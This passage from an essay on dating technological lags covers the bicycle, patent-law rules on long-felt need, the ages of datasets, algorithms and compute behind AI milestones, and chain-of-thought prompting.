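There is also evidence that people could signal in detail without telescopes. In the ninth century, a Byzantine admiral could give at least eight tactical commands with a flag. In Cornwall in the 1660s, a watcher on a scaffold directed fishing boats towards shoals of pilchards by moving his body and holding up signs made with feathers. The naked eye is enough over a few hundred metres, and a fleet in formation could have passed a message from ship to ship.

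Howes blames neglect, saying there were too few inventors, especially ones working on communication. Olex (2021), in *The Painful Task of Thinking Belongs To Me*, instead attributes the Royal Navy's reforms to changes in its officers' ethos before and during the American War of Independence. Numbered flag systems came into use in the later eighteenth century and, according to Kent's *Flag Signalling at Sea*, let ships hold conversations for the first time, though rather stilted ones.

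If officers had little wish for such conversations before their ethos changed, Crawford's second gate, the market gate, would have opened only around the 1770s, leaving almost no lag. But a lack of interest among the people who stood to benefit is what Howes means by neglect. If the market gate includes that lack of interest, the delay disappears from the count even though no one has shown that an earlier system was impossible or useless.

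A reader of Crawford's newsletter made a similar complaint, that social context can explain any delay and so the model is "not really falsifiable". Crawford did write that he could not immediately think of a gap his model failed to explain, but his earlier work includes a good candidate, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733. It sped up weaving with some wood and string, in an industry that had employed vast numbers of people for thousands of years. In Howes's account, which Crawford (2019) quoted, Kay had no special training or incentive. Weavers hounded him out of the country because the device saved labour. Crawford's model includes taboos of this kind as a cause of delay, and they may explain why few people tried, but they don't explain a delay of five thousand years very well.

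### Ball bearings and the bicycle

Crawford's work on the bicycle shows how much a single part can change the estimated lag. In 1817 Karl von Drais introduced his two-wheeled "running machine", which had no pedals and moved when the rider pushed his feet along the ground. In 2019 Crawford described it as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, and argued that early experiments did not need better materials. On that view, people could have built one about two thousand years earlier.

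The computer scientist Nick Szabo then told him that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, which might have been essential to reduce friction. The first patent for ball bearings in a carriage axle dates from 1794, so if the machine needed them, the lag is 23 years. However, the entry in The Roots of Progress's running list of late inventions mentions only "brass bearings", which could mean plain bearings, smooth metal sleeves around the axle. Craftsmen had made sleeves like that since antiquity, so if Drais used them, the lag is about two millennia.

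Either way, the problem dates back to at least 1696, when the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam published a list of useful and entertaining problems, including how to build a carriage that its owner could drive without horses. The lag from Ozanam to Drais is 121 years. During that time inventors built several human-powered carriages, all apparently too heavy to be practical. Crawford thinks the key insight was to copy the horse instead of the carriage. Ozanam may have delayed the answer by describing the problem as how to build a carriage.

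Drais's machine was not yet a practical bicycle. He covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage, but IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* calls the design too heavy and clumsy. Pedals arrived by the 1860s and the high-wheeled bicycle around 1870. In 1885 John Starley produced the first commercially successful "safety bicycle", which had a chain connecting the pedals to the wheel. By 2022 Crawford no longer found it surprising that the bicycle came so late, given the materials, manufacturing and market size of earlier times.

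That is more convincing for the chain than for the pedals. Small, light chains of even quality needed precise metalworking, and Hans Renold didn't patent the roller chain until 1880. But a pedal is a crank, and people had turned grindstones with cranks for centuries, so no missing part explains the gap of at least four decades between the running machine and the pedal-driven bicycles of the 1860s.

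### A working example or a practical version

Potter asks when a team could have built a working example, and Crawford asks when someone could have made a practical version that people would buy. Crawford's rule excludes the light bulbs before Edison's, which gave light but burned out too soon or needed platinum. That is reasonable for explaining economic growth, because those bulbs changed very little.

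Potter's looser rule suits a different question, whether an idea was neglected, because impractical versions are evidence of what people could think of and put together. In his earlier study, he counted Lilienfeld's 1926 patent because it bears on whether somebody else would have come up with the idea of the transistor, though he said he would not credit Lilienfeld as a co-inventor. The looser rule also removes the need to guess what buyers in another century would have paid.

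Another reason is that many famous firsts were impractical. The Wright Flyer's longest flight lasted 59 seconds, and wind wrecked the machine the same day. The Wrights did not have an aircraft that could turn at will and stay up for half an hour until 1905. Under Crawford's rule, the 1903 machine was a prototype, so the lag from the late 1880s grows by two years. Dating a discovery by the first public demonstration that something works belongs with Potter's rule, because a demonstration can succeed long before there is a product.

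Whichever rule someone prefers, it has to apply to both ends of the lag. The bicycle shows what happens otherwise:

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden wheels with iron tyres, by Roman times | Running machine, 1817 | About 1,800 years or more |
| Ball bearings, 1794 | Running machine, 1817 | 23 years |
| Roller chain, 1880 | Safety bicycle, 1885 | 5 years |
| Wooden wheels with iron tyres, by Roman times | Safety bicycle, 1885 | About 1,900 years or more |
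| Ball bearings, 1794 | Safety bicycle, 1885 | 91 years |

The lags in the last two rows begin when a crude bicycle was possible and end when a good one went on sale. This counts the time it took to develop pedals, rubber tyres and chains as time when people failed to think of the bicycle.

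## Patent law counts from when the problem was recognised

For decades, courts and patent offices have had to date lags, because a long lag can help an inventor win a patent. Inventors cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The European Patent Office (EPO) calls this requirement "inventive step".

Whoever applies this test has already seen the invention, and most inventions look simple once someone has explained them. Evidence of what people in the field did at the time partly corrects for this. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court listed "long felt but unsolved needs" and the "failure of others" among the evidence judges may consider. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office still follow that case under the office's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024).

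If competent people wanted a solution for thirty years and none of them found it, the solution probably wasn't obvious. An earlier start to the count therefore helps the patent owner against anyone challenging the patent.

### The American rule

US patent examiners count how long a need has been felt from the date when someone had identified and stated the problem and people were trying to solve it, not from the date of the most relevant earlier document. The rule is in section 716.04 of their manual, *Long-Felt Need and Failure of Others* (2022).

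The rule comes from *Texas Instruments Inc. v. U.S. Intern. Trade Com'n* (1993), decided by the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. The case concerned a way of sealing computer chips in plastic. Liquid plastic rushing into a mould can damage a chip or its wires, so Texas Instruments injected it on the far side of the metal conductors. The court upheld a finding that this was not obvious.

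This start date is the problem-framing date with the extra condition that somebody was working on the problem. For sex in bacteria, the count would start with Sherman and Wing's search in 1937, not Browning's 1908 paper.

The manual also requires that ordinary workers in the field recognised the need, that nobody else had already met it, and that the invention does meet it. In the 1967 case *In re Gershon*, an applicant failed the recognition requirement because the inventors were the first to notice the problem, so nobody before them could have felt a need for a solution or failed to find one.

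Under this rule an unnoticed problem has no lag, even if people could have noticed it a century earlier. In the EPO's *T 0002/83 (Simethicone Tablet)* (1984), the judges accepted that discovering an unrecognised problem can justify a patent even when the solution is "retrospectively trivial". That is fair to the inventor, but it doesn't help measure how long a problem was neglected. The American rule would leave out the decades in which biologists failed to ask whether bacteria have sex.

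A need can also end before the invention said to meet it. The Federal Circuit's *Newell Companies, Inc. v. Kenney Manufacturing Company* (1988) concerned window shades that customers could fit without tools. Rollers that slide to the right width were already on the market, but most shade material needed cutting, and the kinds that people could tear along scored lines let light through at the lines. In 1972 a vinyl that solved this problem, made by Sean Corcoran, who lived in Ireland, went on sale in the United States. Ferguson, a manager at Newell, learned of it in late 1973 or early 1974 and mounted it on a sliding roller. The resulting shade sold well from its full launch in October 1975.

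A jury thought the invention was not obvious, but the trial judge overruled it and the Federal Circuit agreed with him. The court held that there was no long-felt need left once Corcoran had supplied the key element. It called attempts that had failed before then "wholly irrelevant", quoting an earlier Supreme Court case. Ferguson had agreed in testimony that nothing could be more obvious than putting Corcoran's material on an adjustable roller.

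Only the two or three years after 1972 bear on Ferguson's step, however long households had wanted such a shade. This is the lag from the latest of the three start dates. Before then, the shade was held up by the lack of the vinyl, which Corcoran provided in 1972.

Without this correction, counting from the problem can produce very long lags. One example in *Origin of an invention*, part of the EPO's guidelines for examiners, is freeze-branding, which marks cattle painlessly by freezing the hide until it permanently loses its colour. The guidelines date the problem to the beginning of farming, so the lag is thousands of years, though for nearly all of that time nobody knew that freezing has this effect.

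### Seven years accepted, thirty-five refused

The boards of appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) decide disputes over whether an invention deserves a patent. Their position on dating, as summarised in the EPO's *Secondary indicia in the assessment of inventive step*, comes from decision T 478/91. The period runs from when the problem became apparent to the filing of the application that solves it. The age of an earlier document might count only if there was an unmet need for the whole time since its publication.

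A lag in patent law ends when the application is filed. Patent offices usually publish the application about 18 months later, so this lag tends to be a little shorter than one that ends with a public demonstration.

The boards have drawn different conclusions from gaps of very different lengths. The 35-year and one-year cases below come from the EPO's *Satisfaction of a long-felt need*.

| Decision | Gap | How the board treated it |
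|---|---|---|
| T 1599/21 | 1 year | Too short to show a long-felt need |
| T 617/91 | 7 years | Supported the patent, in an industry with a strong incentive to improve |
| T 203/93 and T 795/93 | 11 years | Supported the patent |
| T 273/92 | 23 years | Supported the patent, in an economically important and much-studied field |
| T 1014/92 | 35 years | Not enough without other evidence |
| T 626/96 | 60 years | Supported the patent |
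| T 986/92 | 70 years | Supported the patent |
| T 478/91 | 80 years | Supported the patent |
| T 1077/92 | 100 years | Supported the patent |

The board accepted a seven-year gap but refused a 35-year one, so length alone did not decide these cases. In the seven-year case, makers of a type of cast iron had good reason throughout the period to look for safer and cheaper methods, yet they ignored a document that seems in hindsight to suggest one. In the 35-year case, two documents had been available throughout and nobody had combined them, but the board also wanted evidence that somebody had needed the combination. Even in T 203/93, the EPO treated the gap only as additional support for a conclusion it had reached on other grounds.

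The boards do not always follow their own dating rule, either. They counted both the 7 and the 23 years from the publication of an earlier document. But in each case the board noted that the field had been active or had a strong incentive, which makes it more likely that the need existed throughout.

The hundred-year case, the EPO's *T 1077/92 (Hydrogen peroxide solutions/SOLVAY)* (1995), was about keeping acidic solutions of hydrogen peroxide stable. The problem and a ready solution had both existed for a century, and the field had more recently been researched intensively. The board could find no other explanation for the delay, so it concluded that the step must have required inventive insight. This argument depends on ruling out every plausible alternative, and a list of alternatives drawn up long afterwards can easily be incomplete.

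In T 123/97 the board found another explanation for the delay. Customers were satisfied with the old technique, its makers could still improve it, and adopting the new one on an industrial scale would have required a large investment. The industry may therefore have had a commercial reason not to adopt an obvious solution, so the board refused to treat the delay as a sign of invention.

These situations can be hard to tell apart. In T 271/84, companies had run a process successfully for more than 20 years despite its economic disadvantages, and the board took this as support for a patent on a process that avoided those disadvantages. Both industries kept using an old method for years, so they look the same from outside. They differ in how much the old method's drawbacks bothered its users, which a list of publication dates doesn't show.

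### Why the age of the parts proves little

A dispute over an accelerator pedal provides the clearest argument against counting from components. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the engineer Steven Engelgau could patent a pedal that drivers could move nearer or farther away, with an electronic sensor attached at a fixed pivot. The sensor sends a signal to the engine's computer showing how far down the pedal is.

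All the parts were already known. One earlier patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and others described suitable sensors. In a patent, Smith recommended attaching the sensor to the pedal's fixed support so that the sensor's wires wouldn't rub and wear out.

The Court unanimously found the pedal obvious. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that inventions almost always rely on "building blocks long since uncovered", so showing that each part already existed does not prove that the combination was obvious. It also helps to identify a reason to combine them. Here, car makers were moving to computer-controlled engines, which gave designers a strong reason to add sensors to existing pedals, and there were few sensible places to attach one.

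The same reasoning applies to a lag counted from the earliest-possible date. Nearly every technique has old components, so nearly all will have a long lag. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. A field with 1,000 known methods has 499,500 possible pairs, and a laboratory that tested one pair a day would need almost 1,400 years to test them all. A useful pair could remain untried for decades in a busy field without anyone having missed something obvious.

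Only a few combinations are worth considering when people have a particular problem to solve. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if a problem is pressing and people know of only a few options, each with a predictable result, a competent person has good reason to try them. If one works as expected, the success probably came from ordinary skill. A long delay in these circumstances is much better evidence of neglect than the age of the parts, because somebody had a reason to look and few options to try.

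The solutions also have to be predictable. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Court upheld a patent on a battery that used water instead of acid, with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. The materials were familiar, but they worked unexpectedly well together, and earlier publications had warned against using electrodes of those types. Patent lawyers say such publications "teach away" from the invention.

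### Difficulty or neglect

A patent lawyer could argue that the field's belief in smooth functions amounted to teaching away from ReLU, so using it was not obvious. A critic could reply that researchers could easily have tested that belief, so the delay was neglect.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Patent law considers whether a competent person *would* have taken the step, while a charge of neglect depends on whether they *could* have taken it if they had tried. The EPO drew this distinction in T 203/93, where engineers could have used a known method to solve the problem but would not have. In T 330/92, the board described specialists in moulding cash-card holders as "blind" for at least 17 years to what was already in their own literature. It counted this in the inventor's favour, but someone accusing the specialists of neglect could quote the same passage. Both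 readings are accurate if the step was easy to carry out but hard to think of.

Failed attempts are the best evidence of difficulty, provided that they happened after the necessary parts were available. In *Orthopedic Equipment*, a 1983 case in the US manual, an invention usefully reduced the stock that a business had to keep. Nobody could show that anyone had tried to do this before, so there was no evidence of a long-felt need. The EPO took a similar view in T 605/91, where it required various repeated attempts to meet a need, not just one skilled person who had noticed it.

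What people tried also matters. If many of them worked on the problem and none considered the approach that eventually succeeded, the idea was probably hard for them to see. In T 1192/09, the inventors of the closest earlier design took 12 years to propose the improvement. They knew their own design and were still interested in it, so inattention is a poor explanation for the delay.

If nobody tried, the next step is to look for another cause. The US manual cites *Scully Signal* (1977) for the point that a need may go unmet because people lack interest or do not see an invention's commercial potential, even when they have the technical knowledge. Some of these cases are like Crawford's inventions without a market. But a lack of interest can also be neglect, so *Scully Signal* is close to an official recognition that neglect can explain a gap. That explanation weakens the inventor's claim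 that the step was difficult.

Existing patents can also keep people from working on a problem. Duszczyszyn (2018), *Impermissibly Redefining 'Long-Felt Need' Using Hindsight*, describes a court's reasoning about the eye drug Restasis. The court gave little weight to the fact that the drug's maker, Allergan, had met a need, because Allergan's earlier patents had prevented anyone else from developing that kind of product. Duszczyszyn, a patent lawyer, objects that the patents would probably not have stopped others from treating dry eyes in a different way.

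Gaps are hardest to interpret when people urgently needed a solution and nothing prevented them from looking for one, but nobody did. The EPO treats this long inactivity as a possible sign of an inventive step, while a critic would call it a clear case of neglect. The dates cannot show which view is right, but it would help to know how much a trial would have cost and how likely it was to work for someone who did not yet know the answer.

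### Knowing the answer

Anyone who estimates those chances now already knows the answer. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated a warning from *Graham* against reading an invention back into earlier documents. In the pedal case, Teleflex, which held the rights to Engelgau's patent, argued that designers would have avoided the older adjustable pedal because it was bulky and expensive. The Court answered that the older pedal might look inefficient beside Engelgau's design, but designers at the time did not have his design for comparison. Hindsight can therefore make a step look either more or less obvious than it was.

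The Federal Circuit had tried to control hindsight by requiring a challenger to identify a teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine the parts. The Supreme Court thought it had applied this test too rigidly. In many fields people rarely write about obvious combinations, so the lack of a document suggesting one does not show that nobody would have thought of it. Anyone who dates discoveries from published papers has the same problem, because a trick that everyone considers too minor to publish will appear undiscovered.

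Under the USPTO guidance, an examiner who calls a step obvious has to give explicit reasons based on evidence. A claim that a technique was neglected should meet the same standard, using documents and not just common sense to identify who could have tried the technique and what reason they had to try it.

Hindsight can also influence how a court describes the problem. Duszczyszyn criticises recent decisions that define a need in terms of the solution that later met it. In a case about the schizophrenia drug olanzapine, the trial court described the need broadly, as one for a safe atypical antipsychotic, a newer type of drug, and found that it had lasted from 1975 until 1990, a lag of 15 years. If the court had described it as a need to treat schizophrenia with olanzapine, nobody could have felt that need before olanzapine existed.

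## Six AI milestones dated from their algorithms and from their datasets

A new AI system can look overdue when its parts are old. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross dated the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six famous advances in AI. The algorithm is the procedure the program follows, and the dataset is the collection of examples it learns from or consults.

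| Milestone | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 years | Over 1.8 trillion words and word pieces from web and news pages | 0 years |
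| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet labels photographs almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 years | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 years |

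At the time of the six milestones, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3. Wissner-Gross inferred that data might have been the limiting factor, and that better datasets could perhaps speed up breakthroughs tenfold. If he was right, little of the 18-year delay was due to neglect of the algorithms, because nobody could have shown what they could do until somebody assembled the right examples in the last 3 years.

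### Old ancestors and new editions

He dated the two ingredients differently. In five of the six cases, he described the winning system as using a "variant" of the old algorithm, but he counted from the original version. The Atari program, for example, combined a deep neural network with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions lead to reward. DeepMind first published that combination in December 2013. If the algorithm is dated from then, it was about as new as the dataset.

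However, he dated Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, from their latest update, in 2010. Dating Wikipedia from its launch in 2001, as he dated the algorithms from their first publication, would make it 10 years old instead of 1.

Subtracting each algorithm's age from the date of its milestone also shows that all six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992. The later the milestone, the older its algorithm looks, and most of the 18-year average reflects how long after the 1980s the milestones came.

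### Why the newest ingredient looks decisive

Suppose a breakthrough needs six ingredients, and each arrives at a random moment in the 25 years before it. The ingredients are 12.5 years old on average. The newest is older than some age a only if all six are, which has probability (1 − a/25)<sup>6</sup>. Adding this up over all ages from 0 to 25 gives an average age of 25/7, or about 3.6 years, for the newest ingredient. The oldest averages 21.4 years, six times the average for the newest.

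So a gap as wide as the one Wissner-Gross found can appear even when no ingredient is special. Anyone who looks back from a success will find an ingredient that arrived shortly before it, and that ingredient will look like the one that had been missing. It may have been, but its age is not evidence either way.

Wissner-Gross, however, compared the same two kinds of ingredient each time, an algorithm and a dataset, rather than just picking whatever was newest. The dataset was younger in all six cases. If either were equally likely to be younger, the chance of that would be 1 in 64, so the regularity he found, that successful AI projects use recent data, is probably real.

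The datasets behind these milestones may be recent simply because people keep replacing datasets with larger ones, and a team normally uses the latest. If a new edition comes out every four years, the edition in use will be two years old on average, even if the previous one would have worked just as well. Data can also be recent because a breakthrough is already close. For example, a company with a promising translation system has a good reason to collect text for it.

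The result also depends on the choice of cases. Wissner-Gross described his six as among the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years, and gave no rule for choosing them or for deciding which dataset was the key one. He included only successes, so a large dataset that produced no advance could not count against his conclusion. In a later advance, by contrast, the data came before the algorithm. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it on translation data released in 2014.

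### Computing power

Wissner-Gross's essay mentions hardware only in passing, in a phrase about optimising old algorithms for "the available hardware of the day". Computing power also arrived late in these cases. Deep Blue used hundreds of purpose-built chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Wissner-Gross dates its collection of grandmaster games to 1991, but an earlier version of the machine still lost to Kasparov in 1996.

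Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blamed the same kind of long delay on hardware. Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed about three decades before researchers widely accepted the approach. Training these networks consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and many of the multiplications can run at the same time. Ordinary processors handled this work badly, but in the 2000s researchers began to use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, which handled it well.

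Hooker's case rests both on GPUs having arrived last and on the earlier lack of a usable machine. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, and several groups tried to build specialised hardware. Most of the machines that became operational were better suited to logic programs, and promising later ones were too expensive to keep improving.

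Even so, GPUs may not have been necessary. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats with a 2013 project that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. The GPUs made the work affordable to many more people, which moves the earliest-enabled date for a university laboratory but not necessarily for Google. Hooker acknowledges it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

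### Evidence that an ingredient was necessary

The best historical evidence that a discovery depended on a particular ingredient is a failed attempt that had everything else. Sherman and Wing's search for sex in bacteria, which lacked only a way to kill off the parent cells, was close to this. For a dataset, the evidence would be a team's poor results from running the winning algorithm on the older, smaller collection.

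A failed attempt still needs checking for other causes. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple method of adjusting a network's weights, was inherently worse than a newer method called Adam for training transformers. A 2025 study found only a very small gap when stochastic gradient descent had the right settings, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to poor tuning.

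Another test is to hold one ingredient fixed and see whether progress stops. ImageNet was available for a public competition in 2010, when the winning program's five best guesses missed the right label for 28% of the pictures. In 2014 GoogLeNet missed it for under 7%, with a training set of about the same size. ImageNet may well have been necessary, but something else was missing in 2010, and better algorithms were part of it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which analysed a hundred computer vision models, estimated that better algorithms had the same effect on ImageNet performance as doubling computing power every nine months.

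For recent techniques, researchers can compare the effects of algorithms and data by combining versions from different years. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author did this for language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest compute budget, models trained on the 2025 text matched the performance of those trained on the 2019 text with 12.0 times less computation. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

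This supports Wissner-Gross's hypothesis much better than his own table does. A model that added the two gains together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so the gains were mostly independent. At least at this scale, someone in 2019 with the text of 2025 could therefore have had most of its benefit without waiting for a new recipe.

But most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl. Part of the improvement came from better ways to choose text, such as training a separate program to predict which pages will help a model. Choosing text is also a technique that people can neglect, so a dataset may have arrived late because nobody thought of a better filter sooner.

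The result may not hold for large models either. Patel and his co-author suspect that small models gain more from careful selection because they have little spare capacity, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. The Pile, a newer and more varied collection, did much worse in their tests than the 2019 text, probably because the test questions had little to do with its patents, legal opinions and computer code.

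### Whether new algorithms need large computers

If a lack of computing power held back better algorithms, long lags in AI may mostly measure the wait for chips. The computation needed to try an idea is easy to confuse with the computation needed to see its benefit.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the total computation used for the experiments in the original paper for each of 36 innovations. The innovations were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose makers published detailed accounts of their training. About half could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, an AI chip released in 2022.

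Eight H100s have nearly a hundred times the capacity of the eight-GPU machine used for the transformer in 2017. The transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, or five and a half days on that machine at full speed. A machine a tenth as fast would have taken about eight weeks. Both would take longer in practice because programs rarely run at full speed. Hardware from a few years earlier might have been enough to find the transformer, if anyone had thought of it.

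Other innovations had to wait for hardware. PTD-P, a 2021 method of splitting one model across thousands of chips, needed very little total computation, but its developers used more than 5,000 times the transformer team's hardware capacity. They needed the chips to show that the method worked.

Barnett found that the computation used in published experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible computation. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that ideas became harder to test, since researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Counting failed and unpublished runs would raise the total, while a team with few chips could have managed with less computation.

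In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished innovations that help at every scale from those whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs. They noted that people may first think of the second kind during small experiments. The researchers trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights and measured how many times more computation the ordinary model needed to match each modified one. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

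| Change to the model | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.870 | 1.350 |

Sparse attention makes a model compare each word with only some of the earlier ones. Someone who tested it on the smaller model would have had good reason to drop it, so its earliest-enabled date is later than the date when somebody could have run that test. However, results from two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the figures for the larger model are puzzling. At that size, both kinds of attention reached a lower error than the ordinary model did, which by the paper's definition should give a figure of at least 1.

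Multi-query attention also shows that how visible an improvement is depends on what people measure. Its main advantage is that a trained model produces output faster. In the original 2019 experiments, it made part of that process about 12 times faster, but this speedup would not show up in a test of training efficiency.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how the value of a technique grows with scale. They were trying to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold saving overall. Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold saving.

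They concluded that much of the difference came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. To match the performance a transformer reaches with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. At a higher level of performance, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they estimated that the switch alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. The switch and a later correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

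Sanderson and colleagues warn that such techniques may look modest in small tests, so a shortage of computing power can delay their discovery as well as their use. But their smallest comparison suggests that the transformer's discovery did not have to wait for more computing power. A GPU from 2012 could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations in under an hour, and a nearly eightfold saving is hard to overlook. The transformer in this comparison included improvements made after 2017, so a first attempt in 2012 would probably have done worse. They also cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

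The larger figures are less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from small experiments to the largest training runs. The effect can also reverse, so that small experiments overstate a technique's benefit. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared methods of adjusting a model's weights during training. The best newer methods were up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard one on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Some earlier claims of a twofold gain came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned version of the old one.

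*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why so many successful algorithms work best at large scale. Developers were building ever larger models, so they looked for algorithms that suited large models. If their computing power had been fixed, they might have found algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, some techniques for small models may have been discoverable for years while most of the people who could have found them were working on large ones.

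## Chain-of-thought prompting: waiting for a large enough model

Some experiments are easy to run but still have to wait for an enormous model, and chain-of-thought prompting is one example. The user uses the prompt to show a language model how to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

The standard illustration puts a solved problem in the prompt before a new question. In the solved problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the task is to find how many he has now. An ordinary prompt includes only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working: Roger started with 5, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model's output was 27 with the ordinary prompt, but with the chain-of-thought prompt the model generated the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9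 and reached the correct answer, 9.

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. When it writes down a step, that step becomes part of its input, so it can build on the result instead of solving the whole problem at once.

Chain-of-thought prompting is now mostly obsolete. Developers train models to reason in writing without examples, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes these reasoning models as specially trained versions of ordinary language models, and mentions one from OpenAI that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Even the written steps may become less important. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model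 would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues named the technique in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight problems with worked solutions and used them in their prompts for four of their five collections of maths problems. They compared the results with those from ordinary prompts, which gave only questions and answers, and did not retrain any model.

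The hardest collection was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that mostly take several steps. These are the percentages that models of different sizes solved, from a later revision of the paper that cites work from May 2022:

| Model | Weights | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
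| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smallest models did worse with the technique than without it. They wrote fluent but illogical steps. Even the middle-sized PaLM made such mistakes. Asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

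In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern Branwen uses a simple calculation to explain why a model's size matters so much. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. On a five-step problem, a model that is right 50% of the time at each step succeeds 3% of the time, one that is right 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time succeeds 95% of the time. Gradual improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the accuracy of final answers.

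Wei and colleagues also checked that the steps themselves caused the gain. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts. It did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps (6.4%), gave its reasoning after the answer (6.1%), or wrote only an equation (5.4%).

The wording of the examples mattered less than the size of the model. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and their prompts scored 15.5% and 17.6%, against 14.3% for the original set. Examples from GSM8K, with solutions by paid crowd workers, scored nearly 13%. So anyone who had the idea and a large enough model would probably have seen some benefit on the first attempt, at least on arithmetic. Wording mattered more on other tasks. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that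 worked perfectly.

### Fifty-six months or two

The idea of having a model write out its working was several years old. In May 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to explain its solutions to algebra problems in ordinary language. The transformer followed a month later. In May 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 popularised few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI researchers published GSM8K in October 2021, and the company removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November.

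| Starting event | Date | Lag to January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues train a model on written reasoning | May 2017 | 56 months |
| Transformer paper | June 2017 | 55 months |
| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | 20 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 3 months |
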